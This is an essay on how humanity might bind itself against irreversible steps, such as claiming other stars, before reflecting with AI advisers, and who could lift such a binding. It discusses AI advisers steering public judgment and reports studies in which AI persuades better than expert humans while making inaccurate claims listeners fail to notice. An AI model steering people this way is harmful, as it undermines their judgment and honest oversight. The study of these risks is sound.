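# Who may lift a civilizational self-binding, and under what conditions

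## What the binding is for and how its release can fail

A civilizational self-binding is a commitment that humanity, or a coalition strong enough to act for it, makes now to restrict what it can do later, because it expects something to distort its later judgment. Individuals often bind themselves for the same reason. A gambler asks a casino to turn him away next month, and a patient with a recurring mental illness signs instructions for treatment that she expects to refuse when she is ill. Political theorists often see a constitution, which stops an ordinary majority from changing some laws, as a nation binding itself in the same way.

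Very capable AI gives civilizational self-binding a new use. People may soon work through their deepest moral and political questions with AI advisers, and advisers good enough to help may also be able to talk people into almost anything. Humanity might therefore put certain irreversible steps out of its own reach before consulting them. If that commitment turns out to be a mistake, someone must be able to lift it, but whoever has that power becomes a target for persuasion, bribery or replacement. Release could depend on the later public, a body of custodians, a set date, everyone at once, or an independent test.

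### Why bind before reflecting

The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes a period in which humanity, having reduced its risk of destroying itself to an acceptable level, works out what is valuable before arranging the universe's resources accordingly. Estimates of its length vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests centuries or more, the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps a million years. In AI-assisted reflection, AI systems act as advisers, which could make the period much shorter. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that rapid AI progress will resolve long-running moral questions within a few years.

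Reflection, however long, is worthwhile only if its conclusions can still make a difference. If a few states have already divided up the stars for good, a later discovery about how to use them well comes too late. That is why a civilization might forbid some steps until it has finished reflecting. The EA Forum entry also records an objection, credited to Stocker, that making humanity safe enough to reflect would itself require the large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to settle, about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. A self-binding is open to the same objection, because people who have not yet reflected must choose what to forbid, and they may choose badly.

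Expecting to change one's mind is no reason to bind oneself. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates this with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that slightly older boys do not, so he can foresee that his preferences will change. He would still be wrong to swear off girls for life, because he has no grounds for thinking that his older self will judge worse than he does. Binding makes sense for someone who distrusts their later judgment. A society about to reflect with AI has reason to hope that its values will mature, as Mark's will, but also to fear *adviser steering*, in which an AI adviser moves people towards a conclusion by means other than the conclusion's being right, whether or not the adviser intends it. Experiments on AI persuasion give this fear some support, and no reliable test distinguishes maturing values from steered ones. *Full-Stack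 Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems and institutions together, lists as an open research question how to tell genuine moral assistance by an AI from subtle manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to bind oneself. According to Verbeek, Jon Elster holds that a person commits herself by acting now to reduce her later options, for instance by taking a road home that does not pass the bar. Verbeek thinks a decision can be enough without any such obstacle, because a settled plan resists reconsideration until new information turns up. That may be enough for one person on the way home, but it offers little protection against a persuasive adviser, who supplies new information or something that looks like it.

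### When a binding becomes lock-in

Elster's kind of commitment, carried far enough, ends in lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (Forethought, 2023), defines this term. A feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The paper's examples include human extinction and the departure of many independent groups to colonise space in different directions, after which nobody can coordinate them again.

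Ord defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it requires deciding whose abilities count, which is hard when someone has designed the beings in charge to dislike the change. Their definition depends only on probability. A ban that nobody can lift therefore counts as lock-in from the day it takes effect, however cautious the motives, and so does a ban that people could lift but almost certainly never will. The three authors concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. For a self-binding, much of that difference lies in whether and how anyone can lift it.

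Until recently, no ban was impossible to lift, because states break treaties and each generation dies. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how AI could change that. A dominant power could train an AI system to understand a constitution and make enforcing it a goal, then give the system authority over military and police machines. It could store copies in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions have not drifted. Two countries could bind each other in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's systems. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding commitments of indefinite length. Short commitments can also be extended. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself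 for the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see some merit in a middle course, an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. That is sensible for most purposes, but it is a problem here because a steering adviser would influence both voting and moral reflection.

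### Ulysses and the men who held the ropes

Most writing on self-binding goes back to a story that Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) tells in Homer's *The Odyssey Book 12*. The Sirens sing so beautifully that sailors who hear them never go home, and the bones of earlier visitors lie heaped around their meadow. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen, the crew must tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they must tie him tighter. Ulysses passes these orders on. When the ship comes within earshot, the Sirens promise him that whoever listens "goes his way a wiser man". He longs to hear more and signals with his eyebrows for the men to free him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, tie him tighter. Once the ship has passed and the song has faded, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

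Three details make the arrangement work. Ulysses has told the crew in advance to treat any plea for release as a symptom, so they disregard it however well he argues. The crew cannot hear the song, so it cannot sway them. His release depends on the ship's position, which the song cannot change. The Sirens' offer of knowledge also matters, because a society reflecting with AI advisers would hear much the same offer, and in its case the offer might be honest.

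In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students of international political economy how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The crew can tell because Circe knew what the Sirens were, and Ulysses repeated her warning to them before they sailed within range. Humanity has no equivalent of Circe, so it would have to guess in advance which of its later opinions will deserve trust, and it may not be able to shield anyone from persuasion for as long as the reflection lasts.

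Later in the same book, Homer describes a binding by oath instead of ropes. Ulysses makes his men swear not to touch the cattle of the sun god. Contrary winds then hold them on the god's island for a month, and their food runs out. While Ulysses sleeps, Eurylochus, one of the two who had tightened the ropes, argues that starvation is the most pitiful of deaths and that they can build the god a temple when they get home. The men agree and slaughter the cattle, and Zeus promises to destroy their ship. Everyone bound by the oath heard the argument against it, and nobody outside the oath was there to hold them to it. But Eurylochus's argument had some merit, because the men were starving and the oath made no provision for that.

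### The four parts of a release rule

A release rule specifies who may lift a self-binding, on what evidence, by what procedure, and what happens if nobody decides. When Odysseus is tied to the mast, his crew decide when to release him. Their evidence is that they have rowed past the Sirens' island, and his own wishes don't count. They untie him by hand, and if they do nothing, the ropes stay on. The crew's later oath not to harm the cattle of the Sun specifies none of these things, so the men improvise a release in the middle of a crisis, on the advice of the most persuasive person present.

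Evidence is probably the hardest part of a release condition to write. Forethought's essay on early agreements, in discussing how to void a bad deal, raises the questions of who would adjudicate, by what standard, and how they would distinguish a genuine mistake from regret at the outcome. A court that voids a contract for mistake considers what the parties could have known when they signed. That standard is too narrow for a civilization's commitment, because a ban may have been wise when it was adopted and still deserve lifting once people learn something nobody could have known then. But a population that had been successfully steered toward lifting the ban would also say that it had learned better.

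Drafters can easily neglect the default, which is whether the commitment stands or lapses if no decision is made. The default determines the outcome whenever the deciders deadlock, disband or refuse to meet, so those who prefer it can get their way by causing delay.

### The ban on space claims

To compare release rules, suppose that the major powers agree to ban permanent claims to resources outside the solar system. Anyone may send a probe to look, but no state, company or person may acquire lasting title to another star or its planets, or sign a binding agreement to divide them. AI systems inspected by all parties enforce the ban. MacAskill makes a similar proposal in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), suggesting that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of resources there, conditional on international agreement. He also argues there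 for making major commitments explicitly temporary.

Suppose that in year 12 of the ban, the AI advisers report that the ban rests on a moral mistake, because leaving nearly all resources unowned and unused wrongs the people who could have lived on them. A large majority of the public comes to agree. The advisers may have found a real error, or they may have steered everyone toward this view, perhaps without intending to. Nobody can tell which, because the argument would be convincing in either case, and the people best qualified to check it have spent 12 years thinking with the advisers' help.

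Lifting a well-founded ban could do irreparable damage, as Forethought's essay on path-dependence explains. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. A rule of finders keepers would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Events could also move fast, because the Sun's total output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. If a legislature changed its mind a year later, any spacecraft it sent after them would start a year behind.

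*Metis AI* (2026) summarises Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's finding that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to act differently later has a positive value of its own, which economists call the quasi-option value. Lifting the ban uses up this value, while keeping the ban preserves it as long as somebody can still lift the ban later.

Keeping a mistaken ban also does harm, some of it permanent. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase matters equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a certain 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). An even split would give each side 5,000. Both want the split only while neither is confident of winning,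 so a ban that blocks such an agreement until one side has pulled ahead permanently destroys the gain.

### Two errors and the expected loss

A release rule can therefore fail in two ways. *Wrongful release* is lifting a commitment that should have stood, and *wrongful retention* is keeping one that should have been lifted. Let q be the chance that the ban is mistaken, given everything known in year 12. Let f be the chance that the release rule lifts the ban if the ban is sound, and m the chance that the rule leaves it in place if it is mistaken. H is the harm of wrongful release and E the harm of wrongful retention. Wrongful release requires a sound ban, which has probability 1 − q, and then an error of probability f. Wrongful retention requires a mistaken ban and then an error of probability m. The expected loss is the sum of the two harms, each weighted by its probability:

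(1 − q)·f·H + q·m·E

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the ban is mistaken (q = 0.4), and that keeping a mistaken ban until the question next comes up causes a loss of E = 10, in arbitrary units. A lenient review lifts a sound ban 30% of the time and keeps a mistaken one 10% of the time. A strict review lifts a sound ban only 1% of the time but keeps a mistaken one 60% of the time. If lifting a sound ban causes a loss of H = 100, the expected loss under the strict review is 0.6 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.6 from wrongful release plus 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 from wrongful retention, or 3.0 in total. The table compares this with the alternatives. All the numbers are illustrative.

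| Response to the demand for release | f | m | Expected loss, H = 100 | Expected loss, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant it automatically | 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 6.0 |
| Lenient review | 0.30 | 0.10 | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| Strict review | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Refuse it for now | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The lenient review does slightly better when the two harms are equal, but the strict review does much better when wrongful release is ten times as bad. H multiplies only f, so a larger H increases the harm from each wrongful release without changing the harm from wrongful retention. Avoiding a few wrongful releases then justifies more retention errors. With these error rates, the strict review is better whenever H exceeds about 1.15 times E.

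But if the strict review lifted sound bans 5% of the time instead of 1%, its loss at H = 100 would rise to 5.4, and flat refusal would do better. A review that looks careful but is moderately easy to capture can therefore be worse than no review.

A ban that nobody can ever lift is not necessarily the safest. The expected loss from refusal is only 4.0 in the table because the question will come up again, which keeps E small. Under a permanent ban, E is the loss from wrongly refusing release for all time. If that is as bad as wrongful release, 100 units, the expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40.

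The value of q needs as much scrutiny as the harms. Suppose that before year 12 people put the chance of a mistake at 0.2, and that the advisers and the majority would condemn a mistaken ban with probability 0.8 and a sound one, through steering or honest error, with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, their condemnation raises q to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4, the figure used above. If the probability of their condemning a sound ban were only 0.02, q would be about 0.91, and the lenient review would do better even at H = 100, with a loss of 3.6 against 5.5. If it were 0.8, the same as for a mistaken ban, their verdict would carry no information and q would stay at 0.2. Which of these figures is right depends on how easily the advisers could have produced the same majority against a sound ban, not on the size of the majority. In year 12, the people who must estimate this are still taking the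 advisers' advice.

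## Letting the later self revoke

The simplest release rule lets the people living under the commitment at the time decide whether to end it. In the space example, the public of year 12 could lift the ban by an ordinary vote, with no evidence beyond their own judgment. The ban would stand until they voted to lift it. Wrongful retention is unlikely under this rule as long as the public recognises that the commitment is mistaken. But the people who decide whether to end the binding are the same people it was supposed to protect from adviser steering. Some philosophers go further and deny that a commitment on these terms binds anybody.

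### Hobbes's argument and the replies

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws. He can repeal any law that troubles him, so he is free whenever he wants to be, and "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Janis David Schaab's *Binding Oneself* applies the argument to individuals. If we had duties to ourselves, we could release ourselves from them. Nobody can have a duty they can release themselves from. So nobody has duties to themselves.

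Many defenders of such duties reply that we cannot waive them. For a civilization, that would mean a ban that nobody can lift, which is lock-in. Other defenders give more useful replies, accepting that we can waive these duties but trying to show that something still binds us.

Daniel Muñoz, whose view Schaab discusses, concedes to Hobbes that a sovereign who has banned littering has no reason not to litter, only a reason not to litter while the law stands. But he thinks a duty like this can still be genuine. If he promises a friend a lift from the airport, knowing the friend will let him off if he asks, he has a duty to the friend, but it only rules out failing to turn up without asking first. Similarly, under a revocable ban on space claims, a state would have to get the ban repealed openly before it could take a star. That would help against one rash government, but not against a whole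 public that has changed its mind.

Paul Schofield thinks this is too weak to count as a duty. He compares someone who can waive her own duty to a detainee who holds the keys to her handcuffs. In his view, a duty to oneself binds when it is owed to oneself at a different time. A man who would rather play video games than finish a paper may owe the work to the person he will be in two months, when he will regret missing the deadline. Only that later self could release him, so he cannot release himself now. Schaab objects that a release granted in two months comes too late to change whether today's idleness was wrong, so nobody could ever use the power to grant it. Schofield's view also seems to forbid sensible trade-offs, such as a painful operation next month that prevents more pain over the following years.

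In a civilizational binding, an earlier public binds a later one. If the later public owed it to the founders to keep the ban, only the founders could waive it, and they would have had to do so before the later public existed. If they died without waiving it, the ban would be permanent.

Schaab's own answer leaves the power of release with the present self but makes it hard to exercise. One version comes from Yuliya Kanygina, who holds that people release themselves only when they act on their considered commitments. On her view, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty to avoid self-harm, but a leading scientist who injects herself after weighing the danger to her health against a possible breakthrough has released herself. In Schaab's version, someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot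 waive that duty merely because, as a gamer, he would rather play.

Schaab defends this with a series of imaginary cases. If Schofield's later self could grant a release by travelling back in time or by telepathy, the duty would still bind until he did so. The philosopher and the gamer are like the telepathic pair, except that they share one head at one time. Schaab argues that if the duty binds in the earlier cases, it binds here too, so what matters is that the release comes from the right point of view.

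For a society, this suggests counting a vote to lift the ban only if it expresses the public's considered commitments. But a steered public could pass that test, and steering is much harder to recognise than bravado. After 12 years of talking to persuasive advisers, people may endorse repeal calmly and at length, for reasons that fit their deepest values, and still be wrong because the advisers selected those reasons.

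Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the case of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should regard the man who asks as somebody else. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that the middle-aged man cannot release her, because she made her promise to the young one.

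This avoids Hobbes's argument, since the nobleman no longer has sole power to release himself. But he has decided in advance that any change in his ideals is corruption. His wife's promise would apply whether he had grown greedy or discovered a better way to help the peasants. Verbeek's 11-year-old, who finds girls disgusting, could have asked a friend for the same kind of promise to hold him to that view later.

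### Whether a later public is the same self

The nobleman has one body and one life, unlike a society. Jon Elster suggested in 1979 that a society could bind itself in a similar way, with periodic elections protecting the electorate from its own impulsiveness. Christina Rothwell recounts in *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) that by 2000 he called this a mistake.

One of Elster's two doubts was that constitutions bind people other than those who write them. A smoker who wants to quit has a part that plans and a part that craves, and the planning part has some claim to be in charge. No group in society has a comparable claim over the rest, since society, as Elster put it, has "neither an ego nor an id". When one generation writes rules for the next, some people are binding others. Thomas Jefferson made the same complaint.

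Elster also doubted whether constitutions bind at all, since they can be amended to allow what they forbid. He observed that framers who make sure a constitution cannot become a suicide pact may also stop it from preventing suicide. He saw almost nothing outside society that could enforce the binding. International institutions such as the World Bank can make it expensive to break a commitment, but not impossible. AI systems that enforced a space ban could make the forbidden act impossible. That would answer this doubt, but it would give the founders even more power over people who never agreed to the ban.

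Rothwell thinks both doubts wrongly assume that people can be committed only to what they have chosen. She argues that a generation can inherit commitments, and that constitutional commitments are meant to be undemocratic. She also finds an answer to the second doubt in Elster's own early work. A smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up can still smoke, but not without sarcastic comments. A rule can therefore constrain people by changing the consequences of an act. This is a good reply to the charge that revocable rules do nothing, but a much weaker reason for the later public to defer to the founders once the two disagree.

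Defenders of constitutional courts often compare judges to Ulysses's shipmates, who keep the ropes tied. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that the comparison works only when the binding guards against aberrations. It fails when people have changed their minds about something on which reasonable people disagree. Kis (2009) explains why in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Ulysses knows in advance which of his judgments the song will impair, so he can disown them. A constitutional convention and a later legislature may differ only in how many people hold each opinion. Entrenching the convention's view then settles a disagreement in favour of whoever decided first, rather than correcting a weakness.

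János Kis answers that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if nobody is ever irrational. If one way of deciding is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, they may commit themselves to it and give up the power to act on the results of the other. He adds that Waldron's objections would also rule out elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because representatives can disagree with most voters and do not take binding instructions from them.

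Kis's version fits adviser steering better than the story of the Sirens. The public of year 12 need not be drunk, panicking or bewitched, and it might be better informed than any public before it. The objection to a simple vote would be that voting is unreliable on this question when nearly all the voters rely on the same few persuasive advisers. Somebody has to show that this is true, because otherwise opponents of repeal could dismiss every majority they dislike as the product of steering, and Waldron would be right that they had merely found a way to win the argument about space.

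### The case for trusting later judgment

The people who adopt a self-binding before reflecting know less than anyone who comes after them. By year 12 the public has more evidence, more arguments and better tools for thinking about both. If reflection improves judgment at all, the earliest decisions should contain the most mistakes, and a rule that makes revocation difficult gives the most power to the least informed generation.

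Fairness is also a reason to allow revocation. Waldron argues that majority voting gives each opinion as much weight as it can have while still counting all opinions equally. If lifting the ban takes more than a majority, a vote to lift it counts for less than a vote to keep it. The fact that an earlier majority chose this rule does little to justify the inequality to a citizen who wants the ban lifted.

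*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), an essay in Forethought's newsletter, puts much more trust in later judgment. It proposes that humans eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and revise their values as they learn. Developers can aim for virtue when they build an AI, whereas evolution did not aim for it in us. AIs could also become far more intelligent than people and decide quickly enough to keep up with a period of very rapid change.

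Bentham's Bulldog thinks that nearly all the value of the future depends on answering a few difficult moral questions correctly. For example, totalism judges a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theories count an additional happy life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. The best world under totalism might contain vast numbers of barely happy people, and might be worse than nothing under a critical-level theory. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral theories would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that a future not directed by any moral view would have less than 10% of the compromise's value, or under 1% of the best. Humans who stayed in charge might hear the right answers from AIs and ignore them.

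If this is correct, keeping a mistaken space ban could do enormous harm, and in year 12 rejecting good advice would be the greater danger. The percentages are guesses, though, and someone who thinks many different futures would be about equally good has no reason to accept them. Bentham's Bulldog also sets demanding conditions that should be met before the handoff, including strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and a record of good judgment in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

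An AI that met those conditions would also be a trustworthy adviser, so a public that had verified that it met them could safely revoke the ban by majority vote. Verification is difficult because by then people may rely on the AIs to help them check. A handoff could also be very hard to reverse, so a cautious society might bar itself from making one before it began to reflect.

### How far AI can move people's judgment

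*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of up to 10 turns, in which the model argued for an assigned position. The most persuasive developer-released model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In two direct comparisons, conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

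Training affected the models' persuasiveness more than size did. The researchers predicted that 10 times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Telling them to supply facts and evidence helped much more, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company could therefore make an adviser noticeably more persuasive without building a bigger model, and its users might get less accurate information as a result.

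*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which those experiments did not do. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat ordinary online workers by 8.2. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had defeated them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

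The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Under that limit it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 otherwise. Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation. This is a serious problem for simple revocation, which relies entirely on the public's sense of whether an argument is sound.

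Lifting a ban also takes action, usually a vote, and people do not always act on their opinions. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated, so the arguments that best convince people a ban is wrong may not be the ones that get them to vote against it.

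Evidence on moral values is much thinner. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used an index of how far people's moral judgments moved in the direction the chatbot was meant to push them. Two weeks later, the index was 0.158 for the persuasive chatbot and 0.030 for a neutral one. Fewer than 50 people took part in the follow-up, and the difference was barely statistically significant. A study that small deserves little weight on its own, but the judgments it measured are closer than those in the political experiments to the kind a civilizational ban would rest on.

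None of these experiments resembles 12 years of reflection. The participants in the 2026 political conversations were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, with nobody arguing the other side. In a real debate, rival advisers might cancel each other out, but people who consult an adviser every day get far more than 14 minutes of exposure. People can also be persuaded without being misled, since hearing 37 accurate claims may teach them a good deal.

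The researchers chose the positions, and the models moved people towards them. This matters for release because, if advisers can produce a majority for whichever side they take, the majority in year 12 is very weak evidence about whether the ban is a mistake.

### Anthropic's change to its safety policy

Later judgment can also shift because a commitment becomes burdensome. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adopted a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it should introduce stricter safeguards if its models reached certain levels of capability. Many people took this as a promise to stop developing more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and describes many of the company's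 safety targets as public goals instead of hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Quick tests could no longer show that the biological risks from its models were low, but they could not show that the risks were high either. Governments had been slow to act, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels alone. The new policy does add regular public risk reports and, in some circumstances, review by outside experts.

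In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) gave a more personal account on the day of the release. He had pushed for the redesign for about a year and then led it, and he expected people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment.

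Karnofsky also quoted an escape clause that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested for such policies in 2023. It would let a developer continue if its competitors posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky thought the wording assumed clearer evidence of danger than tests would provide. Such a clause puts little pressure on a company that can revise its policy instead, as Anthropic did without making any such admission.

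Karnofsky describes critics who expect AI companies to do the wrong thing when it matters. They want the companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible, because vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, and some consider any loosening dishonourable. He grants that the worry about motivated reasoning is fair up to a point, but replies that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the right thing if the people who wrote it misjudged the future. It can also lead staff to follow the letter of a rule while missing its purpose, and he thinks the old policy put distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard.

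The timing gives the critics some support. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next major thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the expected security requirements by then without a pause or near-pause, possibly lasting several years. The company therefore gave up the commitment when it was about to become very hard to keep. A company giving in to temptation would do that, but so would one that had honestly discovered a design flaw. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart. Karnofsky's standard requires someone to distinguish good reasons for a change from bad ones, and a company that can revoke its own commitments judges its own reasons.

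### What a waiting period can do

One possible repair is to let the public revoke the ban, but only after a delay. According to Kis, Waldron thinks that a delaying procedure is enough to deal with passing hysteria and that majorities can otherwise keep their full power.

Gambling self-exclusion schemes already work on this principle, letting people reverse their decision only after a delay. GAMSTOP, which covers online gambling in Great Britain, lets people exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. When the period ends, the exclusion continues until they ask to have it removed, and they then wait another 24 hours. Missouri's casino exclusion list was originally for life, but the state later allowed people to apply for removal after five years.

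Whether a delay would also protect people from a persuasive AI depends on how quickly the AI's influence fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and their earlier study included a follow-up after one month.

| Persuader and outcome | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, political opinions (2025) | Set at 100% | 36–42% remained | 1 month |
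| AI models, political opinions (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
| Human persuaders, political opinions (2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable | 5–10 months |
| AI model, charitable donations (2026) | 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |

A single conversation loses most of its effect within a year, but the fading seems to slow over time. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after 10 months, yet about 14% of the AI's effect on political opinions remained in the later study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and participants. It suggests that most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first few months and that a small effect may last much longer.

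That calculation assumes the persuasion stops. Suppose instead that people discuss the ban with an AI adviser every month, that each conversation shifts their opinion by 12.9 points, and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The total shift levels off at 12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points just after each conversation and 0.4 × 21.5 = 8.6 points just before the next. After the first few months, a longer wait makes no difference, because each conversation replaces the influence that has faded since the last.

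The true figure could be lower, because the views of people who already agree have less room to shift, or higher, because people may talk to their advisers every day. Researchers have only begun to measure the effect of repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, and notes that earlier studies often measured opinion only once, right after a single conversation.

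A delay is therefore most useful against something short-lived, such as a panic, a burst of campaigning or an offer that expires. It also gives opponents time to find errors in the case for repeal. It does much less against advisers people consult throughout the waiting period. A society could tell its AI systems not to discuss the ban during that time, but if the ban was a mistake, this would also silence the advisers best able to explain why.

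The earlier example shows how effective a delay would have to be. The ban had a 40% chance of being mistaken, and lifting a sound ban caused a loss of 100. Suppose that waiting causes a loss of 1 if the ban is mistaken, and that the public always lifts a mistaken ban in the end. If a fraction f of the majorities against a sound ban survive the wait, the expected loss is 0.6 × f × 100 + 0.4 × 1, or 60f + 0.4. The delay would match the strict review's loss of 3.0 only if f were no higher than about 0.04, meaning that about 96% of those majorities disappeared during the wait. If lifting a sound ban caused a loss of only 10, the expected loss would be 6f + 0.4, and the delay would match the lenient review's loss of 2.2 if 70% of them disappeared.

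## Giving the decision to human custodians

If the public cannot reliably judge when to release itself, the founders of a commitment can give the power to lift it to a custodian, meaning a person or body other than the bound public. Ulysses's crew were custodians, but they could not hear the song and only had to notice when they had passed the island. Custodians of the space ban would have the harder task of deciding whether an argument that has convinced most of the world is correct. Anyone who wanted the ban lifted, or kept for their own advantage, would also know whom to influence.

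### Designing the body

Suppose the treaty creates a council of 15 custodians. The drafters must decide who chooses them. If governments do, the members may answer to those governments, which is a problem when the ban restrains the same governments. If sitting members choose their successors, outsiders will find it hard to pack the council, but the founders' opinions may persist for generations. Choosing members by lot avoids both problems but doesn't test their competence.

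Short terms give whoever controls appointments frequent chances to replace members, but long terms give outsiders years to bribe or persuade the same people. Staggered terms help. If fifteen members serve nine-year terms and five seats come up every three years, a faction that takes over appointments fills five seats at the first renewal and holds ten after the second, so it must stay in control for at least three years to get a majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic plans something similar for its own board, which will split into three groups with three-year terms once most of the founders have gone, an arrangement that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers. The same delay also protects a captured council, because reformers need two renewals to replace its majority.

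The custodians' mandate could be to decide whether the ban is mistaken, which in year 12 means settling whether leaving stars unused wrongs the people who might have lived there. Or it could be to decide whether the advisers could have produced the same majority against a sound ban, which is more like inspecting an election than doing moral philosophy. The custodians could examine how developers trained the advisers, check whether rival advisers agree, and have the advisers argue the opposite case to new volunteers to see whether they persuade just as many. But a public steered by its advisers can still be right, so custodians with this narrower mandate would sometimes keep a mistaken ban.

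Custodians who can only veto repeal act after the public has voted for it, and the ban ends only if both agree. Someone who gains control of these custodians can keep a mistaken ban in place but cannot lift a sound one. Custodians who can also initiate repeal could correct a mistake that voters have not noticed or do not care about, such as harm to people who have no vote. But someone who wanted the ban lifted would then need to persuade only eight people instead of a majority of humanity. If wrongly lifting a ban is much worse than wrongly keeping it, giving custodians only a veto is safer.

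The council also needs a rule for vacancies. If an empty seat counts as a vote against release, supporters of the ban can keep it in place by blocking appointments. If the remaining members can decide on their own, opponents can wait for the ban's defenders to retire and then block their replacements.

### Ignorance and exposure

Deciding what the custodians may hear is the hardest part of the design. If they have no contact with the advisers, they cannot assess an argument that did not exist when they took office, but if they hear it from the advisers, the advisers can steer them as easily as anyone else.

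Both kinds of custodian fail in the same way. In the running example (a 40% chance that the ban is mistaken, H = 100 and E = 10), refusing release outright has an expected loss of 4.0. Custodians do better than that only if the harm they avoid by lifting mistaken bans exceeds the harm they cause by lifting sound ones:

q·(1 − m)·E > (1 − q)·f·H

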